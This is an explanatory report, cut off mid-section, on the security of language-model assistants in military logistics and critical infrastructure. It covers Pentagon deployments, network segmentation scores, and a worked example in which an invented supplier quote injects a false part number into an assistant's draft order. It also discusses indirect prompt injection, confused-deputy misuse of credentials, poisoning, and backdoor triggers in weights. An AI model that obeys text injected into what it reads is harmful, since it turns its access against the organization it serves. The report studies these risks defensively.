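# Language models in military logistics and critical infrastructure: attack surface, network segmentation and security by design

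## Military logistics networks and where language models connect to them

Military logistics keeps armed forces supplied and moving. It covers working out what units need, buying it, storing it, delivering it and repairing what breaks. Computer networks have carried the records of this work for decades. The US armed forces now use large language models for parts of it, and this use grew very quickly in 2026. Operators of ports, power grids and other critical infrastructure must also decide whether to use them in their own networks.

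A large language model (LLM), or language model for short, is trained on large amounts of text and, on its own, only produces responses to the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by connecting it to data and tools, such as a search over stock records or a form for drafting orders. An assistant is called an agent if it can take actions, such as sending a message or changing a record, without a person approving each step.

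These connections matter for security because a logistics network is a valuable target. An enemy could read it to learn where and when forces are moving, or alter it to delay them without a physical attack. Defenders have long divided the network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and restricted its use to people whose identity, clearance and training they have checked. A language model complicates both measures because it may take in text from one part of the network and write to another on behalf of an authorized user. Security by design means setting security requirements at the start of a system's life and keeping to them until its retirement. Its advocates want organizations to settle how they will handle these problems before they connect the model.

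### What the system does, and who owns it

Suppose a mechanic in a truck company finds a worn fuel pump, describes the fault in a maintenance record and requests a new pump. That request is demand, which planners also forecast from past failures, mileage and expected operations. The supply system then checks whether any depot holds the pump. If none does, a buyer asks suppliers for quotes, compares them and places an order. A depot receives the pump, checks it, shelves it and updates the stock record. Transport planners then find space for it on a truck, train, ship or aircraft and prepare its shipping papers. The mechanic fits the pump and closes the job with a short note, which is added to the records that planners use for the next forecast.

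Because the process is a loop, a mistake at one step carries through to later steps. A wrong part number in a maintenance note can lead to a wrong order, then wasted cargo space on a ship, then a distorted forecast. Much of the information passed between steps is ordinary prose, such as fault descriptions, quotes, emails and shipping notices. Language models handle this kind of text well, unlike older software.

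Much of the infrastructure this loop depends on does not belong to the US military. US Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo for all the other commands. In *Statement of General Randall Reed*, its head, Reed (2025), told the Senate Armed Services Committee that commercial partners and other government agencies augment the command's own forces. In another written statement to the committee, he described the whole enterprise as a network of military commands, government agencies and commercial partners. His predecessor, Van Ovost (2024), told senators that industry is the command's "fourth component", alongside those of the armed services, and that it supplies transport capacity, petroleum infrastructure, global networks and contracts in peace and war.

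Commercial ships carry more than 90 percent of sustainment sealift, the shipping of supplies to forces already deployed, according to *Pentagon leaders defend global military deployments before Senate panel* (2026), a news report on a hearing in March. On land and in the air, the military's dependence on commercial transport varies with the size of the operation. A small special forces team might travel entirely on military aircraft or ships, as retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Civilian Cyber Vulnerabilities Threaten Pacific Deployment Plans*, but a major mobilization draws on commercial rail, ports and aviation. Military logistics also depends on electricity for port cranes, rail signals and fuel pumps, which mostly draw it from a public grid when they are outside a base.

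A commander can therefore secure every military computer and still fail to deliver because someone has shut down a port. *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure* (Fixler, Montgomery and Lane), which the think tank FDD published in March 2025, judged the protection of this civilian layer insufficient. It was a report by CSC 2.0, the non-profit successor to a commission that Congress had created to study defense against large cyberattacks. Among other things, it recommended that the Pentagon add an annex on cybersecurity to its five-yearly assessments of the strategic rail network. More than a year later, an article in The Cipher Brief (2026) made much the same complaint. It said that the Defense Department has publicly identified the strategic ports, rail corridors and airports, but that the collaboration needed to protect them has not happened, and many of the people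 responsible would meet for the first time in an emergency. These judgments come from people who campaign for more investment, and they don't measure how often attackers get into such networks. These campaigners and the generals do, however, agree on who owns the infrastructure.

### Information technology, operational technology and the Purdue model

Military logistics relies on two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) stores and processes business data, such as stock records and email. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as cranes, pumps and fuel valves. A failure in either can lose an organization data, money or time, but an OT failure can also injure people, so engineers are slow to change OT and wary of connecting it to other systems.

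The two need to exchange information. A stock system has to send retrieval orders to a warehouse crane, and a fuel planner needs readings from the tank gauges. Engineers commonly describe the arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts the devices on a site into levels, from the machinery at level 0 up to the corporate network at level 5. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and counterparts in six countries used the model to sort applications of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table follows that document and adds examples from logistics.

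| Level | What sits there | Example in logistics | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators in direct contact with the physical process | Fuel-tank gauge, conveyor motor | Data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Controller that opens and closes a fuel valve | Lightweight predictive models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
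| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Screen from which an operator runs a crane | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, including historians (databases of past sensor readings) | Warehouse control system | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
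| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | IT systems for business processes and decisions | Stock records, orders, email | Language models and agents in business workflows, analysis of OT data together with IT data |

The agencies treat levels 4 and 5 together. When engineers separate them, level 4 usually holds the business systems of one site and level 5 those of the whole organization.

The agencies observe that predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that operators have exported from the OT network. The agencies are describing common practice without counting installations, and nothing technical prevents an operator from putting a language model at a lower level. A model at level 4 has no direct command over a fuel valve, but the records at that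 level determine what the crane fetches, which truck it loads and where the truck goes. Someone who can insert a convincing false order there can therefore move cargo without access to a controller.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, what language models could do for armed forces. For logistics, it listed supply chain optimization, route planning that accounts for terrain, weather and threats, inventory tracking with automated restocking, and maintenance scheduling. When asked what a language model could do alone, it listed only analyzing text, answering questions and producing documents. A model's description of its own abilities is poor evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. The researchers also made two more durable observations of their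 own. They doubted that language models offered much over existing inventory software, and they pointed out that any serious use in logistics would require integration with other tools.

That integration turns a text generator into a security problem. Even an unconnected model can mislead the person who consults it, but a model connected to stock records and an ordering system is also one more program with access to them.

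### The vocabulary of attack and defense

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out or change its behavior. In an ordinary ordering system, these points include the login page, the connections to suppliers and the staff. Adding an assistant extends the attack surface to the text it reads, because that text may contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document or message that the model reads, such as a supplier's quote, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system. The CISA guidance lists prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, in addition to the traditional ones.

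Intruders rarely start on the machine they want. They compromise whichever one they can, often an office computer, and then move from it to others, which is called lateral movement. The standard defense is network segmentation, in which defenders divide the network into zones and allow only specified traffic between them. Between two zones that must exchange data but should not trust each other, defenders may place a demilitarized zone (DMZ), a buffer network that all traffic between the two must pass through. In an industrial site, the DMZ usually lies between levels 3 and 4 of the Purdue model, where IT meets OT.

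Authentication is proving who or what is making a request. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated person or program may read or do. A clerk's smart card and PIN authenticate the clerk, while an authorization rule might let clerks draft orders but not approve payments. A qualified user is an authenticated person who also has the clearance, need and training for the task. An assistant makes authorization harder to reason about because a program sends the request to the database, but the request may reflect the intentions of the clerk, the program's designer or whoever wrote the document the assistant has just read.

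### Current use

The best-documented use in military logistics comes from Transcom during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the war had caused major disruptions in the global logistics network on which the command relies. The war also pushed the command to expand its use of AI. Transcom's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building to the floor of the operations center, beside the people running the movements. Operators brought them problems, and they had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of a tool, which they then refined. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said in an interview for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) that the data scientists and engineers produced roughly 33 applications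 in the first two weeks.

Two of the tools do the kind of work language models are best at. The first processed the hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables that the command's political adviser faced, and summarized those likely to affect Transcom, such as cables about base access or overflight restrictions. The second used 24 hours of data on aircraft movements and cargo flows. Each morning General Reed could ask what had happened in the last day and get an answer in about 15 seconds, including how many movements had run late. Samuelson said a team of four or five people used to spend hours on the same summary.

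These numbers come from Samuelson and measure speed, not how often a summary left out an important cable. The 33 applications cannot all be counted as language models, since the team's output included dashboards. Some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn, so a tool built in a day may stay in service for many months.

All of them ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges satellite imagery, sensor readings, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence into one interface. Samuelson listed secure development among its attractions. Using the platform is sensible for a team with a 24-hour deadline, which has no time to design access controls from scratch. But the safety of each small application then depends heavily on the platform's controls, and a great deal of sensitive data is within reach of whatever the team builds next.

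The other large deployment, GenAI.mil, is far broader and less specialized. It is the Pentagon's general platform for commercial language models, open since December 2025 to service members, civilian employees and contractors who log in with a military identity card. On August 31, 2026, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced that Grok for Government, a model from Starshield AI, would join Google's Gemini on the platform, and gave supply chain management as one of its uses. The department said in the same release that the platform had over 1.7 million unique users, out of more than 3 million personnel. In a second release that day, it announced ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's assistant for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

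Most of GenAI.mil's growth came early. The platform passed one million users by February, two months after its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) reported over 1.6 million within the first six months. These totals include everyone who has ever tried the platform, so they overstate routine use. An estimate of daily use is a better guide. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference on September 22 that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office.

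Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure that conflicts with these, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, and attributed it to a senior official. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so either the total had jumped or the officials were counting different things. The department's releases support only the lower figure.

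The platform's security depends more on how much it can reach than on how many people have logged in, and its reach is growing. The CDAO is connecting it, starting with Gemini, to GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. Personnel have also built agents on the platform. Harper cites an official count of 100,000 from earlier in the year, and the CDAO later put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Neither figure distinguishes programs that act on their own from programs that only answer questions, which makes a large difference when estimating the risk.

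Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil are both accredited at Impact Level 5 for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The department uses its impact levels to check that cloud services and the environments that host data are safe and comply with its policies. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Level 5 is the highest authorization for non-public, sensitive unclassified data. The accreditation concerns where the data is stored and who can access the servers. A model in a well-protected data center can still act on a malicious sentence in a document that an authorized user has uploaded. This risk will soon extend to more sensitive material, because Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

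Reed, Transcom's commander, spoke at the same conference as Mazol and argued that modern supply chains have a "self-induced vulnerability" because their designers assumed a safe environment, trimmed every reserve and made deliveries regular, which lets an adversary study the pattern and strike it. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports his view that AI would let the command randomize its routes and send supplies forward based on forecasts, even under attack and with poor communications. He also warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

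Reed was speaking of AI in general and offered no test results for either claim. Optimization software is better suited to randomizing routes than a language model, although a language model might well explain the resulting plan to a planner or turn it into orders. The two claims are also connected, because a system that varies its routes has to know where the ships are, which ports are open and what supplies each unit has left. An adversary who can falsify those inputs can steer the routes while they still appear random. Reed seemed to accept this when he listed scarce data and flawed synthetic data among the command's problems and said that it was building a "secure, authoritative data layer".

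### A fictional depot

Real military networks are secret, and published studies each describe a different one. A small invented example makes it easier to compare them. Imagine a supply depot with 100 machines, which its managers have sorted into five zones of 20:

- the supplier portal, where outside companies submit quotes and delivery notices
- the office, with email and staff computers
- stock and ordering records, which hold what the depot has, what it has ordered and the maintenance notes that mechanics send in
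- transport planning, where staff assign cargo to trucks and trains
- warehouse automation, which runs the cranes, conveyors and sensors

The first four zones are IT, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. Warehouse automation is OT and covers levels 0 to 3. Assigning machines to zones limits an intruder only if the depot also blocks all traffic between zones except what it has specifically allowed.

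The managers are considering a parts-ordering assistant. It would read the maintenance notes to find which parts the mechanics need, read the suppliers' quotes to find the best offer, and draft an order for a clerk to check and send. If the managers later let it send small orders without the clerk, to save the clerk's time, it would become an agent rather than an assistant. This might require changing only one setting.

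Even as a drafting tool, the assistant would need access to two zones, the supplier portal and the stock and ordering records. People outside the depot write the quotes, and the clerk may never have met the mechanics who write the notes. The proposal does not connect the assistant to transport planning or warehouse automation, but every order the clerk approves creates work for both.

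## Why a language model adds ways to attack a connected system

The depot's assistant would take in its developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the mechanics' notes and the suppliers' quotes to draft an order. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an assistant keeps them all in a single memory. A sentence from a supplier therefore reaches the model in the same form as an instruction from the depot, which is the starting point for most of the theoretical case that language models add ways to attack a network.

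### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The formula does not separate instructions from data. A developer can state in the text which parts are trusted, but, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out, the calculation still depends on all of the text.

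Developers can also put labels around a supplier's quote and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes an injection less likely to work, and later experiments measured the reduction. But the labels rely on a habit the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

A similar problem, called SQL injection, occurs in SQL, the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose the depot's website lets suppliers look up an order by its number, and its code inserts whatever the supplier types directly into an SQL command. A supplier who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the command, and perhaps read or delete other companies' orders. Developers can prevent this with a parameterized query, which gives the database the command first, with a placeholder for the order number. The database parses the command before it looks at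 the supplier's text, so it can only treat that text as a value, such as the number of an order that does not exist.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and several other old flaws that let data act as commands. According to the paper, filters that tried to recognize malicious input kept failing against the older flaws, while designs that prevented input from acting as a command succeeded. Natural language, however, has no grammar that would let a database-style parser tell data from commands, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

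In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts that the two attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous. Someone who sees prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will expect a new kind of parameterized query, and may trust a product that promises one. He argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so organizations should reduce its likelihood and impact, and may have to do without a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because developers had built so many websites without protection. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers now build generative AI into most applications without protection.

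The argument shows that current models don't guarantee a boundary between instructions and data, but not how often that boundary fails. People also receive both in the same language, and a clerk who finds "approve this" in a price quote will usually ignore it. A model might become just as dependable. Even so, a low failure rate protects less against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can reword the quote and submit it again.

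### The confused deputy

A program that follows a stranger's instructions does little damage unless it has authority that the stranger lacks. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave the compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

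According to Hardy, the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code for debugging output was correct until the engineers added the permission, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The depot's managers could make the same mistake by changing a setting to let the assistant send small orders. The code would stay the same, but any quote the assistant read from then on could lead directly to a purchase.

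A supplier is allowed to submit a quote but not to write to the ordering records, while the assistant is allowed to do so. If a line in the quote changes what the assistant writes, the supplier has used the assistant's access to influence those records.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give capabilities they already had. This works because the compiler's code can use the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. It is harder to trace the origin of an assistant's draft order, since every text the assistant has read may have influenced it. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), working out how much each text contributed is difficult and usually requires access to the model's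 internals, which most commercial services don't provide. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Capabilities can still limit what the assistant can do, but they can't show whose instructions it is following.

### Biba's integrity rule

Military computer security in the 1970s was mostly about secrecy, meaning who may read what. Kenneth Biba examined who may change what in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He listed several threats, including one part of a system supplying false data to another. He also distinguished direct threats, such as an improper write to a database, from indirect ones, in which a program uses data that a malicious source has prepared. He compared the first to attacking someone with a knife and the second to poisoning their food. A system can stop a direct threat by checking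 only who is writing to what, but to stop an indirect one it must trace where the information originally came from and how it got there.

Biba's rule gives every program p and every piece of data d an integrity level, I(p) or I(d). In its strict form, p may read d only if I(d) ≥ I(p), and may write to d only if I(d) ≤ I(p). A program therefore can't take input from less trusted sources or alter more trusted data. A milder form, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything, but after p reads d, p's level becomes the smaller of I(p) and I(d).

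Suppose the depot assigns level 1 to suppliers' quotes, level 2 to mechanics' notes and level 3 to the ordering records, and starts the assistant at level 3. Under the strict form, the assistant can't read the notes or the quotes. Under the milder form, it drops to level 2 when it reads a note and to level 1 when it reads a quote, and after either it can't write to the ordering records. Both forms would block the attack, but they would also prevent the assistant from doing the work the managers want it to do.

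The usual solution is to let the assistant save its draft at level 1 and have a trusted person check it and raise it to level 3. Narisetty and colleagues call this step endorsement and allow no other way to move information to a higher level. The integrity of each order then depends on the clerk's check, and that check disappears if the managers turn the assistant into an agent.

Recent writers have restated Biba's idea for language models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should drop to those of the data's source. David C recommends nearly the same rule, which he found in an online exchange between Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a depot assistant that has read a stranger's quote should be able to do no more than the stranger could.

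### From a false line to a wrong order

A supplier's quote for the fuel pump could falsely state that the manufacturer has replaced the old part number with a new one. The assistant would find the request for a pump in the maintenance notes, read the quote and draft an order with the new number. Because the draft is in the depot's own format, the supplier's claim would look like the depot's information, and the clerk could approve it. The depot would then receive a pump that doesn't fit the truck.

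The quote contained no instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity* calls this kind of attack data injection and describes two ways it can work. In the pump example, false data changes a value that the assistant passes to a tool. Data can also change what the assistant does next, for instance if a quote mentions a revised price list and the assistant opens it to be helpful. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that a boundary between instructions and data would not be enough, because an agent has to read data to make decisions, and false data can steer those decisions without being mistaken for a command.

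Computer scientists have a strict test for unwanted influence, called noninterference, which a system passes only if changing a protected input cannot change an output that someone else observes. The test would be too strict for the depot, where the quote is the input and the order is the output, because a lower price ought to change the order. *AgentSecBench* adapts a version that permits specified kinds of influence. The depot could then allow the price to affect the order and forbid any effect from the rest of the supplier's prose. The false part number would still get through, because the assistant needs to read part numbers. A simple check against the manufacturer's catalog, which needs no language model, would catch it.

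The same false line could deceive a clerk who reads quotes without an assistant. The assistant increases the risk because the clerk may stop reading the original quotes, and because wording that works once may work on every order the assistant drafts.

### Credentials, suppliers and other attack points

An assistant also comes with accounts, software and outside companies. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defenses, concluded that systems built on language models inherit the threats of ordinary software and add new ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts an ordinary software flaw as a language model vulnerability only if the model changes how an attack proceeds or what it can achieve. SQL injection counts, for example, when a model writes the SQL.

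**Stored credentials and tool connections.** The assistant needs an account on the ordering system, and the depot has to store its password or key somewhere. Thieves look for stored credentials in any software, and any program may have more access than it needs. With a language model, an attacker may not need to steal the key, because a sentence in a quote can cause the assistant to use it. The model may also choose when to contact the ordering system and what to send after it has read the quotes, whereas the developer of a conventional program decides both in advance. David C advises assuming that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools could do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that developers should keep passwords out of the assistant's standing instructions, since an attacker may get the model to reveal them.

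An assistant that answers questions about parts needs access to notes, quotes and stock records, often through a searchable copy that puts them in one place. Search engines and data warehouses also concentrate information, and they too can let users retrieve documents they were never supposed to see. A language model makes the search faster and easier. Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, warned that an intruder with a stolen office account could use its built-in assistant to find and remove relevant documents in seconds instead of days. Logistics data is especially sensitive to this because a fuel order, a stock transfer and a sailing date may each be harmless, but together they can show where a unit is going. An intruder using a planner's account could have the assistant summarize all three.

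**Model and software suppliers.** The assistant would depend on many software libraries, and a flaw or malicious change in any of them could expose the depot. Defenders already manage this risk by listing components, checking digital signatures and installing updates. The model file is less familiar to them. It consists of numbers, called weights, instead of readable instructions. A signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but reviewers can't check the weights line by line, as they could source code, for hidden behavior that only a certain phrase triggers. Attackers may also tamper with the small add-on files that specialize a model for a task.

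**Cloud links.** If the depot rents a model from a cloud provider, every request sends text outside the depot. This is mostly the familiar risk of outsourcing, which contracts, encryption and accreditations such as Impact Level 5 address. But people may reveal more in a chat window, where they can explain their situation, than in an order form that takes a part number. Kucharavy and colleagues gave the example of an administrator who reveals what software the organization runs by asking a chatbot for a script for a particular version of a program. They suggested that Swiss federal offices host their own model and block outside ones.

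**Training-data poisoning.** An attacker who can add to a model's training text may be able to change its later behavior. A falsified parts catalog corrupts ordinary software too, but staff can find and correct the bad entry. Deleting a document after a model has learned from it does not remove its influence from the weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore distinguish poisoned training data from poisoned documents that an assistant only looks up. The depot can remove documents of the second kind. The assistant would at first only look up the maintenance notes, but they would become training data if the managers later used them to train a specialized model.

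**Denial of service.** Attackers have long flooded websites with requests until the sites stopped responding. Overloading a language model can take fewer requests, because one very long document, or one question that sets off a chain of tool calls, can use a lot of computing time. Where the depot pays by use, an attacker can run up the bill without stopping the service, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. An outage matters less if the clerks can still compare quotes by hand.

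### How military researchers make the case

In a review published in March 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, Kucharavy and colleagues predicted that language models would "augment cyber-attack surface by orders of magnitude", but they gave no count or calculation to support the figure. The review was led from the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency. They compared language models with programs open to SQL injection and noted that for a model, the user's text is itself the command. They also recommended banning such models from the control and diagnosis of critical physical systems. Their point about commands and data still applies, but some of their other reasons are out of date. The review describes models that can attend to about two pages of text and cannot reason beyond what they have often seen in training, which is no longer true.

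Yorkman and Reith (2025), of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, surveyed the literature for the Defense Department in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*. They divided the risks into weaknesses of the model itself, such as leaks of training data, bias and false statements, and deliberate attacks, such as manipulated prompts and poisoned data. They found no design that provably prevents a model from memorizing and revealing private information. They also warned that many defense systems run on outdated computers that lack the capacity for modern AI and its safeguards. The survey includes no experiments and says little about tools or agents. It is therefore more useful for understanding what a model might reveal than what an attacker might make it do, which is the greater concern for a system that places orders.

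The most skeptical papers come from the Australian Army Research Centre. *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* concluded that these models "may never be secure enough for widespread use" in the army, though it allowed that they suit lower-stakes work such as summarizing. It also pointed out the irony that armies, after spending generations replacing loose language with fixed formats and codes, would now be bringing in the least constrained software anyone has built. A separate article from the centre had predicted that supply chains would become more vulnerable as digitization expanded. That prediction applies to any networked software, including language models.

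Freestone (2026) developed the argument in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a longer paper from the same center. Freestone argues that natural language is ambiguous and depends on context, and that better models will not change this. In Freestone's view, armies should assume that attackers will compromise these systems at some point and should use them only where the consequences are minor, such as translating, summarizing or querying internal databases. Armies should not let agents issue orders or operate a user's computer, according to the paper.

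The paper treats two problems as one, though they need different remedies. Ambiguity explains why an assistant might misunderstand an honest clerk, but prompt injection can work with a perfectly clear sentence. The depot could reduce both problems by making suppliers fill in a form with fixed fields and no room for comments, but it would then have less reason to use a language model. Freestone acknowledges that stricter formats improve security but reduce flexibility. The advice to keep to uses with minor consequences is also hard to apply in logistics. Ordering one wrong fuel pump is a minor error, but repeating it across a fleet is not, and the assistant would draft both orders in the same way.

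### When the added attack surface is small

These papers mostly discuss models with access to something valuable. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that the same malicious text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can write to a database. Suppose the depot used a model that only answered questions from published repair manuals, with no tools and no link to the depot's records. An attacker who altered a manual could cause a wrong answer, and a repair based on it might damage a truck, but the attacker could not read the stock records or place an order. The model would add very little attack surface, though the depot would have one more program to maintain.

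A model could even reduce exposure if it replaced a less secure program. Perhaps the clerks reach the stock database through an old program that logs everyone in to one shared account with full rights. An assistant that could run only a few fixed queries, under each clerk's own account, would leave an intruder with less to exploit. The managers would have to switch off the old program, though, because keeping it as a backup would mean the depot had to defend both. Most of the improvement would come from the narrower permissions, which the managers could introduce without a language model.

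The strongest counterargument is that models help defenders. Kucharavy and colleagues were worried about attackers when they reported that GPT-4 could list exploitable flaws in a piece of code, but the code's owner can run the same search first and repair the flaws it finds. Models have become much better at this since 2023. Despite expressing doubts in the paper, Freestone recommends that the army use them to screen large volumes of text for likely attacks, although a screening model reads the same hostile text and may be misled by it. Neither use requires authority over orders, so the depot could have a model inspect its source code and incoming messages without giving it write access to the ordering records.

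## What network models say segmentation can and cannot contain

The depot's managers could also connect the assistant and rely on network segmentation to contain any damage. How well this works depends on which machines can exchange data and how many steps separate a supplier's quote from a crane. Researchers study this by modeling the network as a graph, where each machine is a node and an edge links two machines if the network's rules let them communicate directly. Lateral movement is then a walk along the edges, and segmentation removes edges.

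### A single score for segmentation

Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposed a score based only on the number of edges. A network of n machines has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. If the rules permit E of those pairs to communicate directly, the network's segmentedness is

S = 1 − E / [n(n−1)/2]

S is the chance that two machines picked at random may not communicate directly, so it is 0 if every machine may contact every other and 1 if none may. In a network of n machines, an intruder who breaks into a random machine can reach, on average, (n−1)(1−S) others in one step. With 1,001 machines, raising S from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts that number from 700 to 200.

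Large organizations rarely have a complete list of permitted pairs, so Dube estimates S by picking pairs at random and testing whether a connection gets through. With M tests, the standard error is at most 1/(2√M), which it reaches when the rules permit half of all pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a margin of ±0.1, M must be at least 1.96² / (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04, so 97 pairs are enough. A margin of ±0.05 takes 385 pairs. The formula does not contain n, so these sample sizes suffice for 1,000 machines or 100,000, provided that staff choose the pairs at random.

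Simulations on networks of 100,000 machines confirmed that the estimates center on the true value. But a sample can still miss many permitted connections. Dube's calculation starts by assuming that networks typically permit about 1% of pairs to connect. If none of the 97 sampled pairs can connect, the calculation gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 1.5%. In a network of 10,000 machines, 1.5% is about 750,000 pairs.

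### The depot's score with an assistant

Suppose every machine in the depot can contact all the others in its own zone and none outside it. Each zone of 20 machines has 190 pairs, so E = 950 out of 4,950 possible pairs, and S = 0.808. Each machine can reach 19 others, and an intruder who starts in the supplier portal can't leave it.

The managers then install one assistant on its own machine and link it to one gateway machine in each zone. This adds five edges and 100 possible pairs, so E is now 955 out of 5,050 and S rises to 0.811. The depot appears slightly better segmented, but an intruder can now get from any machine to a machine in another zone in at most four steps, by going through the local gateway, the assistant and the other zone's gateway.

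The score rises because the assistant may contact only 5% of the other machines, while the average machine may contact 19%. An assistant linked to as many as 19 machines would still raise the score. The table compares this design with three others and with the original network.

| Arrangement | Permitted pairs | S | Average direct reach | Pairs with a path between them | Most steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
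| Five separate zones, no assistant | 950 of 4,950 | 0.808 | 19.0 | 19% | 1 |
| One assistant, one gateway in each zone | 955 of 5,050 | 0.811 | 18.9 | 100% | 4 |
| One assistant linked to all 100 machines | 1,050 of 5,050 | 0.792 | 20.8 | 100% | 2 |
| A separate assistant in each zone, linked to all its machines | 1,050 of 5,460 | 0.808 | 20.0 | 19% | 1 |
| One assistant, gateways in the supplier portal and stock records only | 952 of 5,050 | 0.811 | 18.9 | 28% | 4 |

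The two designs with the highest score both let an intruder out of the first zone. The separate assistants keep all five zones apart and do not change the score, but none of them could do the job the managers want done, which requires both quotes and stock records. A clerk could copy text from the portal's assistant to the one in stock records, and any false part number in that text would cross between the zones even though the graph contains no path between them.

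The last row is closest to the managers' proposal. An intruder in the supplier portal could reach 40 machines instead of 19, but could not get into the office, transport planning or warehouse automation. This row's score is almost the same as the score for the assistant with five gateways, which opens the whole depot to the intruder.

Random sampling would not reveal the difference either. A sample of 97 pairs has a margin of error of ±0.1, far larger than the change of 0.003, and would miss all five of the assistant's links about 91% of the time. The managers could check every pair in a network as small as the depot's, but in a large one they would do better to list each new assistant's connections than to wait for the next survey.

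Dube deliberately left the arrangement of edges out of the score to give practitioners one number that requires no assumptions about attackers. The paper states that the score does not account for movement over several steps, but elsewhere calls it "a direct proxy for the difficulty of unauthorized lateral movement". That description is reasonable when an organization removes permissions from a fixed set of machines, because removing an edge can never create a path. It does not hold when the organization adds a machine that bridges zones, as the depot would.

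### Counting longer paths

The simplest remedy is to count the pairs that have any path between them, as the table does. Network analysts put the permitted connections in a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if machine i can contact machine j, and a 0 otherwise. The same entry in the kth power of the matrix, Aᵏ, gives the number of routes of exactly k steps from machine i to machine j. Adding the powers for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows which machines an intruder could reach in any number of steps.

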